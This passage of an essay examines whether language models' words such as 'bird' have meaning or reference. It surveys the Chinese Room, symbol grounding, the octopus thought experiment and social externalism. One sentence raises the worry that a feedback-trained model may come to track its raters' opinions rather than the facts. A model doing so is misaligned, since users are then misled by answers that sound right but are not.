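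In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim and colleagues answer that blind and sighted people resembled each other more than either group resembled the vectors on every feature. The vectors also produced errors that no participant made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Kim and colleagues illustrate their own view with an invented animal. If you learn that "florbs" are a type of bird, you can conclude that they have feathers and wings, even if you have never read "florb" near either word. The goldfish error shows the limits of a simple method from the 2010s, and a current language model is unlikely to make it. The dispute is also partly about emphasis, since Ostarek and colleagues point out that people must learn the kinds themselves somehow, most likely from language.

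### Different causes for different features

No single explanation works for everything people associate with birds. Missing experience is a poor explanation for errors about feathers, wings and eggs, because blind people get these right and even simple word vectors contain some of the information. If a model made such errors, its training or the test would be a more likely cause. The same is true of the weak typicality results that Shani and colleagues found in models' vectors.

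For the typical colors of birds, the best-supported cause is that people usually don't mention them. A model that has read enough field guides can make up for this without a camera. Missing sight probably matters most for a bird's overall look. The difference between the outlines of a finch and a wren is hard to put into words, and blind and sighted people disagree considerably when they compare one bird with another.

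The evidence on movement and handling is harder to interpret. People rarely write down how a hen shifts its weight when you pick it up, but they also learn it with their hands, so a lack of written descriptions and a lack of physical experience would both predict the same gap. The recent models in *The Grounding Gap* were still weak on self-motion, and many of them had learned from pictures. But still photographs don't contain movement, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

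A clean experiment would have to vary these causes separately, and researchers could use the florb to do that. They could train several copies of one model on text that never mentions florbs, then give every copy the same stories about florbs, written by people who leave out the obvious. One copy would get only the stories, and another would also get sentences stating the obvious, such as that the florb was green. A third would get pictures instead of those sentences, and a fourth would get both. If the sentences helped with color as much as the pictures did, omissions in the text would be enough to explain that gap. If the pictures helped with the florb's outline and the sentences didn't, that would point to missing sight. Each copy would need to take several kinds of test, some before and some after practice with the rating scale, so that nobody mistook unfamiliarity with the scale for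 ignorance of florbs.

To separate the effect of acting from the effect of seeing, one model could control a robot that chases florbs around a simulated yard, while another only received the recordings from the robot's camera. Both would get the same views of florbs running away, so if the first model better predicted how close a pursuer can get before a florb flies off, the advantage would have to come from doing the chasing.

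## If a system has never met a bird, is its word meaningless?

A text-only model has never seen, heard or touched a bird, so its conception of birds probably has gaps. Some philosophers and computer scientists go much further and conclude that the model's word "bird" has no meaning at all. Some of them think this is because the model has had no contact with birds. Others think the word would be just as meaningless if the system had watched birds for years.

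### The Chinese Room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) implies that contact with birds would make no difference. The paper discusses programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger. Such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, even though this wasn't stated in the story. Supporters claimed that the program understood the story.

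Searle imagines himself in a locked room with a pile of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to pass out when certain other shapes come in. The people outside know that the incoming shapes are a story and some questions, and they treat what he passes out as answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the story concerned a roast duck, he could answer every question about the duck without knowing that there was one. The argument then runs:

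1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding a language.

This applies to language models too. A patient enough person could do all of a model's multiplications by hand, and to that person the vector for "bird" would just be numbers.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so no part of him could understand it either. This last step isn't reliable, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks. Searle finds it absurd that his head might contain a second understander, one that knows Chinese. He insists that it would know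 only which squiggle follows which, but that is the claim the two sides disagree about.

William Rapaport, whose SNePS program stored "bird" as a node in a network, gives a fuller reply in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007). He compares the man in the room to a computer's processor, the part that carries out instructions, which nobody expects to understand what it is doing. Searle thinks understanding requires a relation between words and things in the world, as well as the handling of symbols. Rapaport replies that a thinker who has taken in the things through the senses has internal representations of the things, the words and the relations between them. These representations all belong to one system, so the relation Searle wants becomes a relation among symbols.

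Rapaport's example comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who proposed that people represent numbers in three ways: as spoken words, as written digits, and as amounts on a mental number line. The number line gives the words and digits their meaning, but all three representations consist of neurons. Similarly, a child's word "robin" may get its meaning from a stored impression of a small bird with a red breast, and both the word and the impression are in her head.

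Searle had already considered a robot with a camera and motors, and he imagines himself inside it. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. By the same reasoning, a current model that accepts photographs of wrens would understand "bird" no better than one that accepts only text. Rapaport agrees that the camera just supplies more symbols, but adds that more symbols are all any thinker gets. When you see a wren, your brain receives a pattern of nerve signals. If those are enough for you, Searle needs to explain why something similar couldn't be enough for a machine.

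Searle's explanation is that brains have causal powers that a program can't have just by being a program. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might have them too. Rapaport complains that Searle never specifies what these powers are, which makes it impossible to check a machine for them. The thought experiment makes it hard to treat good answers as proof of understanding, but it gives no reason to think that the machine's problem is never having met a bird.

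### Harnad's circle of words

For Stevan Harnad the lack of contact is the trouble. His learner with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary goes from one unknown word to the next. Spelled out, the symbol grounding problem becomes an argument against text-only models:

1. You can learn a word from a description only if you already understand the words in the description.
2. So you can't learn every word that way, and some words must connect to things directly, through the senses and action.
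3. A model trained only on text has no words that connect to things directly.
4. So it doesn't understand any of its words.

Someone who has seen birds, long necks and pink things can learn "flamingo" from a sentence. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, calls this indirect grounding and says it depends on direct grounding. He exempts words like "if", which have rules of use but no referent. These make up at most 5 percent of the vocabulary, though they occur constantly. He also reserves "meaning" for whole statements such as "That is a bird", while the word "bird" has a referent. He holds that understanding a statement feels like something, and he thinks ChatGPT lacks both this feeling and the direct connection between words and their referents.

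The first premise fits someone who learns words one at a time. A language model adjusts its vectors together, and perhaps a circle of words is harmless if the meaning lies in the whole pattern. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of $f = ma$, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining each separately. Most people can say little about what force ultimately is, yet their thoughts about it aren't meaningless. The example is only partly helpful, because people have also pushed things and felt them resist.

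Rapaport answers the dictionary objection by saying that a brain is also a closed system, since everything it receives from outside ends up as neurons firing, alongside all its thoughts. A brain is closed in the sense that it contains only neural activity, but his answer leaves out that a passing heron can change that activity, while it can't change what is in a dictionary.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers argues that there could be "pure thinkers", who think without any capacity to sense. If so, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself prove that it can't think. "Bird" is a harder case than "seven", however, because a pure thinker might work out some arithmetic unaided but could hardly work out that there are birds. It would have to learn about them from somewhere, and the question is whether text is enough.

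Many current systems no longer fit Harnad's third premise. A model that learned from captioned pictures has at least some connection between "wren" and the look of a wren. Harnad would ask for much more. His test requires a robot whose conversation and behavior in the world nobody could tell from a person's. He thinks the Chinese Room argument fails against such a robot, because Searle could take over its program but not its sensors and motors, so he couldn't become the whole robot and report that it understood nothing. This is a good answer to Searle, but Harnad's own argument requires only that some words connect to things directly, which is much less than his test requires. A robot that could find, follow and name birds in a garden would seem to meet this requirement for "bird" long before it could pass for a person.

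### Why a camera might not help

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, disagree. They argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using text whose authors have already connected their words to the world. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world:

$$\text{person: } H \to C \to \text{Pred}(W) \qquad\qquad \text{model: } H \to C' \to G \times C' \to O \to \text{Pred}(W)$$

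$H$ is the situation of someone with a question, $C$ is what people have written, and $\text{Pred}(W)$ is the set of claims about the world $W$. To use a model, the person turns the question into a string of tokens, $C'$, and a trained model from the set $G$ turns that string into an output, $O$. If someone asks what color crows are, $O$ might be the string "Crows are black". The last arrow represents how the reader interprets this string as a claim about crows. Another arrow, $x : H \to W$, which people have but the model lacks, stands for direct experience, such as seeing a crow.

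On this account, a photograph of a crow belongs with $C$ because it is a representation that people made and stored as pixels. Even a robot processes only representations of what its sensors register. So pictures and robot bodies give the system richer material, but no arrow to $W$.

The diagram shows this position clearly but isn't an argument for it. Floridi and colleagues chose to assign the last step to the reader and to draw no arrow from the camera to the world because, they say, the robot lacks the "experiential access" people have. If that means consciousness, they need to explain why a word can't be about birds unless its user is conscious. If it means that birds cause changes in the system, a camera provides it. They concede that it is contentious whether a machine with rich enough senses and movement could ever qualify.

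They also discuss experiments by Wu and colleagues (a different Wu from the one who fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini), which measured how a scene affects a word's surprisal, $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives the word. If a picture of a finch raised the probability of "finch" from 1 in 64 to 1 in 4, the surprisal would fall from 6 to 2. A matching scene or caption lowered the surprisal of the right word by more than expected from how often the two occur together. Disabling the parts of the network that carried information from the scene to the prediction raised the surprisal again. Floridi and colleagues consider this only a link between one set of representations and another. That is true, but a birdwatcher who says "finch" on seeing one also relies on such a link.

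Another of their requirements, which has little to do with the senses, is that speakers answer for their claims. A person who writes that crows are black can be asked for reasons. A model that gets negative feedback in training adjusts its parameters, which isn't the same as accepting a reason. This may well show that a model can't make an assertion in the full sense. Whether it also makes the model's word "crow" meaningless is less clear, since a small child who isn't yet responsible for her claims can still call something a crow and be wrong.

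### If the birds disappeared

If every bird on Earth died tonight, a model trained only on text would describe the dawn chorus tomorrow exactly as it does today. Hilary Putnam made this point about apples in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined a machine that converses by exchanging text. It has no eyes or hands, so perceiving an apple never leads it to write "apple", and writing "apple" never leads it to do anything with one. Two such machines could go on exchanging text after the rest of the world had vanished. Putnam concluded that their words don't refer to anything. They only look like words that do, just as a line traced by an ant in the sand might look like Winston Churchill without being a picture of him.

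Putnam knew that his machine was linked to apples through its programmers, but he thought this link too weak. A trained language model has a stronger link to birds. If birds had never existed, people would have written very different books and the model would have come out differently, whereas the ant could still have traced the same line. The model depends only on past birds. So does an astronaut who has left Earth, yet she can still talk about birds. But she has met birds, so her case doesn't settle whether a link entirely through other people's writing is enough. Some philosophers think it is, because speakers can borrow a word's reference from their community.

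Many deployed systems have links to the world that Putnam's machine lacked, so his objection doesn't apply to them. If the birds died, a model that searches the news would soon find reports of it, and one that monitors a bird table would stop reporting visitors.

### The octopus and the cormorant

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what someone intends to communicate with it. They argue that a system trained only on the language can't learn that relation. In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts in and answers in place of one of the islanders.

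In a version of the story about birds, the octopus could have intercepted hundreds of messages about gulls and learned to reply suitably when the other islander complains about the noise. Then a cormorant starts stealing her fish, and she asks how to build something from sticks and string to keep it away. The octopus has never handled sticks or string, so it can't work out what would help. If the cormorant dived past it, the octopus also wouldn't know that this was one of the "birds" in the messages.

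The octopus's failure to give practical help is different from its failure to recognize the cormorant. The first is a poor guide to what a text-only system can do. Current language models can give sensible advice on keeping cormorants off fish, because they have read far more than two islanders could ever write. The second is a better guide, since a system without any input from the world can't recognize anything in it.

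But that failure may be easier to repair than it seems in the story. Piantadosi and Hill cite work showing that models trained on text recover much of the structure of human color space, and that a few labeled examples are enough to align that structure with the real one. If the same held for birds, someone could show the octopus a gull and a cormorant, tell it which was which, and leave it to work out which was the puffin. A system that already accepts pictures needs even less help. Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained only on language, so it doesn't cover a model that learned from photographs of cormorants.

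### Bats and intentions

Giving a model a camera wouldn't answer the argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025). The paper argues that a piece of language has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has the right kinds of intentions and beliefs, and that a language model lacks them. It concludes that what language models produce has no literal meaning.

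The case for the first premise begins with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though no sensible listener would have interpreted her that way.

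"Penguin" isn't ambiguous in English the way "bat" is, but there are infinitely many possible languages in which it means something else. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it means penguins on a given occasion only because the speaker has latched on to the conventions of English. She needn't think about conventions to do this. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, each linked to the word "bat". She means the animal if her thought about the animal explains her words.

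Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even such undemanding intentions because of how they work. A tokenizer splits text for efficiency, and the pieces often don't match units of meaning. The letters of "bat" get the same vector whether the writer meant the animal or the equipment. The network would process its vectors in the same way if they encoded proteins or the brain activity of a fish. Training rewards it only for predicting tokens, so at most it intends to predict the next one.

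The claim about "bat" holds only for the context-free vector. A model's later layers can use the rest of the sentence to represent the two kinds of bat differently, just as they can distinguish a "crane" that is a bird from one that is a machine. The point about proteins is no stronger, since neurons fire in much the same way whether a signal began in the eye or the ear, and they don't need information about its source to do so.

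On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, what a speaker intends depends on which internal representation explains the speaker's words. So a model would mean the animal if some state in it represented bats and explained why it wrote "bat". Researchers can look for such a state by altering the model's internal states and checking whether the output changes. Piantadosi and Hill think that models already have intentions in this sense, because their words come from structured internal states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that these states represent anything except the statistics of tokens. The dispute is then about what makes an internal state represent bats, which is the grounding problem again, so the premise about intentions has added little.

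### Why the answers still seem to mean something

People learn a lot from a model's output, which is odd if the output is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with a version of Putnam's ant example. Suppose an ant leaves a trail that happens to spell out the sentence about the bat. Even if Sita knows an ant made it, she will probably read it as a sentence by pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. They call what she finds "ersatz meaning".

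They think the same happens when someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that bats can. Nothing makes "bat" in this answer mean the animal. The reader chooses that interpretation because it makes the answer relevant and more likely to teach her something than the claim that sports equipment can fly.

This explains how the reader chooses an interpretation, but not why that interpretation so often gives her a true belief. She can learn about bats from a chatbot but not from ants, because people who knew about bats wrote the text the chatbot learned from. This difference makes the ant a misleading comparison. It doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, though, because something can be good evidence without having a literal meaning, just as muddy footprints are good evidence that a heron has been at the pond.

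A photocopier may be a better comparison. A photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, is meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's output may get its meaning from its training text in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy keeps its meaning only if the copying preserves the text. They are right that a model isn't a copier, because it writes sentences about birds that nobody has written before, and Carson's intentions can't determine what those sentences mean. Yet a new sentence can get its meaning from old words and the rules for combining them, which is how people understand sentences they haven't seen before.

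### From postage stamps to birds

Piantadosi and Hill reject an assumption behind the octopus thought experiment, that a word can't have a meaning without a connection to its referent. "Justice" has a meaning, though there is no object to point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion, though none exists. Piantadosi and Hill explain meaning by a concept's conceptual role, the part it plays in the thinker's inferences, rather than by reference.

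Their main example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical one, but a country could make stamps that were glass, too small to see, or, for very large parcels, bigger than a house. Intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the concept can't depend on a known set of referents. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The meaning comes from the concept's links to "pay", "letter" and "deliver". When credit cards changed what paying involved, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card.

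The first half of this also applies to "bird". We can imagine a bird that has no feathers, is too small to see, or lives underground and never makes a sound, so none of the typical features seems necessary. But while anything that does a stamp's job is a stamp, birds have no job that defines them. A machine that sang, built nests and ate worms wouldn't be a bird, but a bald, silent hen would. Descent from other birds seems to be what matters, at least to biologists, and that ties the word to a particular group of animals on Earth. So reference matters more for "bird" than for "postage stamp". Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

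They also explain how a model could pick up a concept's role from text. People's concepts shape what they write, so text carries information about those concepts, much as the moon's movements carry information about gravity. Sometimes a very thin record is enough to reveal a system's structure. Suppose that a pendulum's position at time $t$ is $\cos t$ and its velocity is $-\sin t$. If you plot one against the other, you get a circle. Now suppose you have recorded only the position. You can plot each position against the one a quarter of a swing earlier, which is

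$$\cos\!\left(t - \tfrac{\pi}{2}\right) = \sin t,$$

and you get a circle again, although you never measured the velocity. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 1980 result of this kind to show that we can't easily guess what a learner could recover from text.

But the record of positions won't reveal the pendulum's color, because the color has no effect on how it swings. In the same way, a model can recover from text only what affects how people write. That includes a great deal about birds, such as which ones people eat and which ones sing at night, but it may not include how a hen's weight shifts when someone holds it.

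### Only a trace?

Floridi and colleagues object that the patterns a model learns are "shadows" of meaningful language, because the roles of human concepts depend on people's experience and social practices. Searle had earlier accused his opponents of mistaking the shadows of thinking for thinking.

The model got its pattern from people, but a child also gets much of her concept of a penguin from what other people say, and nobody calls her concept a shadow for that reason. It matters more that the model can use the pattern to infer "it probably hatched from an egg" from "it is a bird", even for an invented bird that nobody has written about. In that respect, the pattern works as a conceptual role and doesn't merely record one.

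The objection is stronger if it is about what the pattern leaves out. On many versions of the theory, a concept's role includes what leads someone to apply it and what she does as a result. The child sees a flutter in the hedge, thinks "that's a bird", and fetches bread. A text-only model lacks both the perception and the action, and has only what comes between them. A system with a camera has a version of the perception, and a robot that scares starlings also has some of the action.

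Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a different objection, which would apply even to "and". An electrical circuit called an AND gate has the same structure as the inferences people make with "and". Its output is on only if both inputs are on, but the circuit doesn't mean anything by this. So the structure alone can't make a model's "and" mean *and*. The word would also have to join meaningful sentences.

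A network that links "bird" to thousands of other words fits far fewer interpretations than a circuit with two inputs, which fits almost any. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that the fit is good enough to be useful. Researchers have matched word vectors from different languages without a dictionary by finding the mapping that best aligns their patterns. So a program could pair "bird" with the German "Vogel" because the two words have similar places in their patterns. Similar mappings connect language models' vectors with those of image networks.

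Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that produces exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means something wildly different by them. A model trained on that community's writing would be the same as one trained on English speakers' writing. If such a community is possible, the pattern of words in the training text doesn't fix what "bird" refers to. Similarly, what is in the heads of Putnam's two thinkers doesn't fix what "water" refers to, since one lives among rivers of H2O and the other among rivers of XYZ. The usual conclusion is that their words still have meaning and that something outside the thinkers helps to fix the reference.

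### Four verdicts

These arguments support four different verdicts on a model's word "bird":

- *No meaning*: the word is a mark that the machine produces, and neither the machine nor the mark means anything.
- *Meaning only for the reader*: the word tells a person something about birds, but means nothing to the machine.
- *Partial meaning*: the word has some of what gives a person's word its meaning and lacks the rest.
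- *Full but different meaning*: the word lacks nothing that a meaning requires, but its meaning isn't the same as a person's.

Searle argues that nothing in the machine has meaning, and so do Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They add that users supply whatever meaning they find in its output. Searle locates that meaning "solely in the minds" of the programmers and users. Putnam's argument that the word doesn't refer applies only to machines without links to the world. Floridi and colleagues more clearly support the view that the word has meaning only for the reader, because they think the output, unlike the ant's trail, inherits structure from what people meant. Harnad's argument also fits this view, as long as the system has no senses.

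The view that a system's words have meaning only for the people who read them is harder to defend when nobody reads them. Suppose one program watches a vineyard through a camera and sends the message "birds in row nine" to another program, which sets off a noise there. If the first program has mistaken a plastic bag for a starling, the message seems to be false, even if no person ever reads it. Searle would say that this is only a metaphor, as when we talk this way about thermostats. But a thermostat has one response to one condition, while the programs in the vineyard might use "bird" in thousands of other messages and draw conclusions from it. The comparison with a thermostat therefore needs more defense than it did in 1980.

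Piantadosi and Hill support partial meaning. They compare a model's concepts to people's concept of water before anyone knew that it was H2O. The word already had a meaning, which grew richer as people learned more. On this view, pictures, sounds and movement would add to what a model means by "bird", but the word would not go from meaningless to meaningful at any one moment. This fits the gradual differences between actual systems better than the other verdicts do. Its weak point is reference, which doesn't seem to come in degrees in the same way. It is hard to see how a word with half of the usual links to other concepts could half refer to birds.

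On Rapaport's view, "bird" has a full but different meaning for a system that has never met a bird. He takes a word's meaning for a system to be its whole place in the system's network, so the meaning is complete however small the network is. ZOOKEEPER's "bird" would then also have a full meaning, consisting of little more than flying and laying eggs, and so would "oveq" in the disguised version of its rule. And since no two people have quite the same network, no two people would mean quite the same thing by "bird". Rapaport accepts consequences of this kind and says that speakers negotiate over their differences. Someone who doesn't accept them can still agree that the links matter, but will want something else to make the child's word and the ornithologist's word stand for the same animals.

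Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Some people say models have only syntax, while others say they have the part of meaning that lies in inference. Søgaard suspects that the two groups mostly agree about what models do. Both can accept that a model reliably concludes from "a wren is in the hedge" that a bird is in the hedge, but they disagree about whether to call that meaning. Whether the model's "wren" refers to wrens is a further question, which a change of terminology won't settle.

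## Can a machine refer to the same birds while thinking of them differently?

Someone who can't recognize a wren can still say something true or false about wrens. So whether a model's word "wren" refers to wrens may depend on more than the model's knowledge and experience. According to social externalism, what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on the speaker's language community. If this is true of machines as well as people, a model could think of birds very oddly and still refer to the same animals as everyone else.

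### Elms, arthritis and curlews

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His ideas of the two trees were the same, but his word "elm" still referred only to elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Putnam concluded that what his word referred to depended on other people who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labor. A few people can identify elms, or test whether a ring is gold, and everyone else relies on them.

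Suppose a woman can't tell a curlew, whose bill curves downward, from a godwit, whose bill is straight or tilts slightly upward. To her, both are brown wading birds with long bills. A birdwatcher tells her that the curlews are back, and she tells her sister. She is talking about curlews, although everything she could say about them is also true of godwits. If the birds turn out to be godwits, she has told her sister something false.

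In a 1979 paper, Burge extends the point from words to thoughts. He imagines a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread from his joints to his thigh, until his doctor corrects him. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that also applies "arthritis" to ailments like the one in his thigh. There he would be worrying about a different condition, and he could be right that he has it in his thigh. Only the community has changed, so it must help determine what he is thinking about.

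A man who thinks godwits are a kind of curlew is mistaken if the local birdwatchers separate the two. He would be right, with the same memories, in a village where everyone uses "curlew" for any long-billed wader.

### From a system's job to its concepts

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied social externalism to chatbots in 2021. (He has since modified his position, as Grindrod notes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024).) The argument runs roughly:

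1. An inner state represents birds only if its function is to carry information about birds.
2. The parts of a system get such functions from what the whole system is for.
3. A pure text predictor is for continuing text, so its states represent words and not birds.
4. A chatbot can be for something in the world, so its states can represent things in the world.
5. If it also has concepts and uses our words for them, those concepts can refer to the same things as ours.

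Butlin's example is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. A bird version might advise people who have found an injured bird. To give correct advice, it would have to keep track of whether the bird can stand and has all its feathers. It would also have to combine these elements freely and make guesses that go beyond what the user has written, so it could meet the recombination requirement for having concepts.

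GPT-3, by contrast, had only the function of predicting text. Butlin argues that it may have answered 64 percent of the questions in one trivia test by representing only that certain sentences are common, not the facts they state. This would also explain why it repeated common misconceptions. People did use GPT-3 for practical tasks, but those uses hadn't shaped it, so they weren't its function in the relevant sense, just as holding a door open isn't the function of a field guide.

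The inference from the whole system to its parts is less secure than it looks. Someone whose only job is to predict what tomorrow's newspaper will say about storms might do best by tracking the storms. Similarly, a network that only has to predict text about birds might do better if some of its states tracked facts about birds, and training would then keep those states for that reason. But successful prediction doesn't prove that this has happened. Grindrod points out that a model could also learn to predict an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing.

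### Three ways to share a concept

Butlin describes three mechanisms philosophers have proposed to explain how people share concepts through language, and argues that each would work for a chatbot.

Putnam and Burge emphasized deference to experts. A system defers if it is disposed to change how it uses a word to match how experts use it. Butlin imagines a chatbot that calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin a "tattoo" and stops when told this is wrong. The bird adviser might likewise call a young swift a swallow until a user who knows better corrects it.

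Laura and François Schroeter put less weight on experts. They argue that people join a shared tradition of using a word by automatically treating it as being about the same thing each time it comes up. When Butlin first heard of an architectural style called "prairie style", he acquired a concept of it from the phrase alone. A chatbot would join the tradition of using "curlew" in the same way if it took a user's word to be about the same thing as its own stored information on curlews.

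Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan explain reference in terms of tracking. If you mention curlews whenever you hear one, and I rely on you, my thoughts about curlews will tend to occur when curlews are around, so you serve as my instrument for detecting them. A chatbot can rely on its users in the same way. Their occasional mistakes don't rule this out, because people who identify birds for themselves also make mistakes.

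### Headaches and the color red

A chatbot can discuss the causes and treatment of headaches but has presumably never had one. Burge's arthritis patient was in nearly the opposite situation, since he had the experience but lacked some of the textbook knowledge. Someone could accept Burge's verdict on the patient and still deny that the chatbot has the concept of a headache.

The objection is most plausible for what philosophers call phenomenal concepts, which a thinker can have only after a certain kind of conscious experience. "Pain" and "red" are the usual candidates. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has learned everything about color from inside a black-and-white room. Derek Ball argues that Mary has our concept of red before she ever sees the color, because she shares our word and we share concepts through words. If he is right, our concept of red isn't a phenomenal concept.

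Defenders of phenomenal concepts can reply that "red" expresses two concepts, and that Mary has only the one that doesn't require experience. Butlin objects that they may then have to hold that Mary and someone outside the room express different thoughts when they both say that seeing red is a conscious state. He also argues that even if there are two concepts, Mary's is enough for her to understand "rashes are typically red", because she knows that red light has a wavelength of about 625 to 740 nanometers and what people associate with the color.

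"Bird" is unlikely to be a phenomenal concept, because no single experience seems necessary for having it. A deaf person may know birds by sight and a blind person by song. So a text-only system could have a concept of the robin even if it lacked a full concept of the red on the robin's breast.

### Feedback and tools

Butlin's verdict on GPT-3 doesn't directly apply to current chatbots, because developers train them on more than prediction. Grindrod reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on human feedback could give a model functions directed at the world. If raters reward true answers, training selects for agreement with the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a few worked examples in a prompt could set a standard of correctness, and that a model could learn the rules of a game such as tic-tac-toe from records of play.

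Grindrod doubts that feedback could determine whether a model's words have meaning, because a model gets most of its ability from earlier training on text. But on a theory based on function, a small change can matter a great deal. A carpenter may need only a minute to turn a branch into a parrot's perch, giving the wood a new function. A more serious worry is that if raters reward whatever sounds right to them, the model may come to track their opinions about birds instead of the birds themselves.

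Tools can reduce this problem. Suppose developers train a model to count ducks on a reservoir by operating a camera, and reward it when its total matches a careful count by an ornithologist. The model then has a job it can do well only by carrying information about ducks. The case is less clear if someone merely connects a finished model to the camera, because the complete system has a new job but that job didn't shape the model. Butlin's theory then seems to support saying that the system represents ducks, while leaving open whether the model does.

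### Words that carry their history

Other philosophers try to explain how a model's words refer without asking what the model is for. They start from Saul Kripke's account of names. Martha, the last known passenger pigeon, died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. On his account, people can still refer to her, even if they can't describe her correctly, because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to those who knew her by that name.

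Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that such chains may allow language models to refer too. In their example, Luke knows of the mathematician Peano only from a sentence that wrongly credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his use of the name refers to Peano. A model has also learned the name from text in which people used it to refer. Each word in its training data has a history that connects it to the world, unlike the shapes in Putnam's ant trail. Mandelkern and Linzen think the main question is whether models belong to our language community.

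Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history alone can't settle what it refers to. The history of "water" leads back to H2O, but also to oxygen, because all water contains oxygen. "Curlew" has a similar problem, since every curlew anyone ever named was also a wader, a bird and an animal. The history by itself doesn't explain why the word refers only to curlews.

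English speakers have evidently solved this problem, and a model may not have to solve it again, but it would still have to inherit their solution. Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but doubts that either condition holds.

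Grindrod tries to do without the intentions by adapting an account of names from Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers from consumers. The keepers who fed Martha were producers, because they could recognize her and add to what people knew about her. Everyone who talks about her today is a consumer, but uses the name no less meaningfully. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. This captures what is unusual about them, since a person who is only a consumer of "Martha" is a producer of other names, such as those of friends. (Evans himself still required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, so Grindrod's version departs from the original.)

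### Reference without human habits

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, go further and argue that theories of reference rely too much on habits peculiar to humans. A network never points at something and names it, but they propose that training can anchor its output to a property instead. Their main example is an invented program that labels loan applicants "high risk", and the proposal applies just as well to the Waterbirds network, which learned to sort birds but relied heavily on the background.

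Cappelen and Dever consider two things a label might refer to: the property shared by all the training examples with that label, or the property the labelers had in mind. In the original Waterbirds training set, a few waterbirds appeared on land, so not all the pictures labeled "waterbird" showed birds on water. Either way, then, the label refers to waterbirds, and the network is wrong when it calls a mallard in a wood a landbird. But if every waterbird in a training set is on water, the pictures share both properties, and only the labelers' intentions favor "waterbird" over "waterbird on water".

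The way a network is scored might also matter. Let $L$ be the probability it gives that a picture shows a bird, and let $A$ be 1 if the picture is labeled "bird" and 0 if it isn't. Two common penalties are

$$\text{Brier} = (L-A)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\big[A\log L + (1-A)\log(1-L)\big].$$

If the network gives a penguin a 1 in 100 chance of being a bird, the Brier penalty is about 0.98 and the log loss (base 10) is 2. At 1 in 1,000, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, but the log loss rises to 3. So training with log loss discourages confident mistakes more strongly. If a network remained confidently wrong about penguins, it might count as representing birds and making a mistake about penguins, on a theory built around the Brier penalty. On a theory built around log loss, it might instead count as representing a strange category, birds other than penguins, and applying it correctly.

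Cappelen and Dever recommend choosing whichever of these theories gives the system's users the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reply that this test is too generous. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only before wet weather, English speakers could learn the forecast from it, but the croak wouldn't be a word. A bird classifier's outputs are better candidates for words than the croak is, because people trained the classifier with labels from their own language. That is a reason to choose a theory based on the system's training rather than on what users can learn from it.

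### Libraries and librarians

A library contains sentences about birds but, unlike a librarian, has no beliefs or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view that language models are like libraries. They argue that even a model's new sentences can get their meaning from older text, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original.

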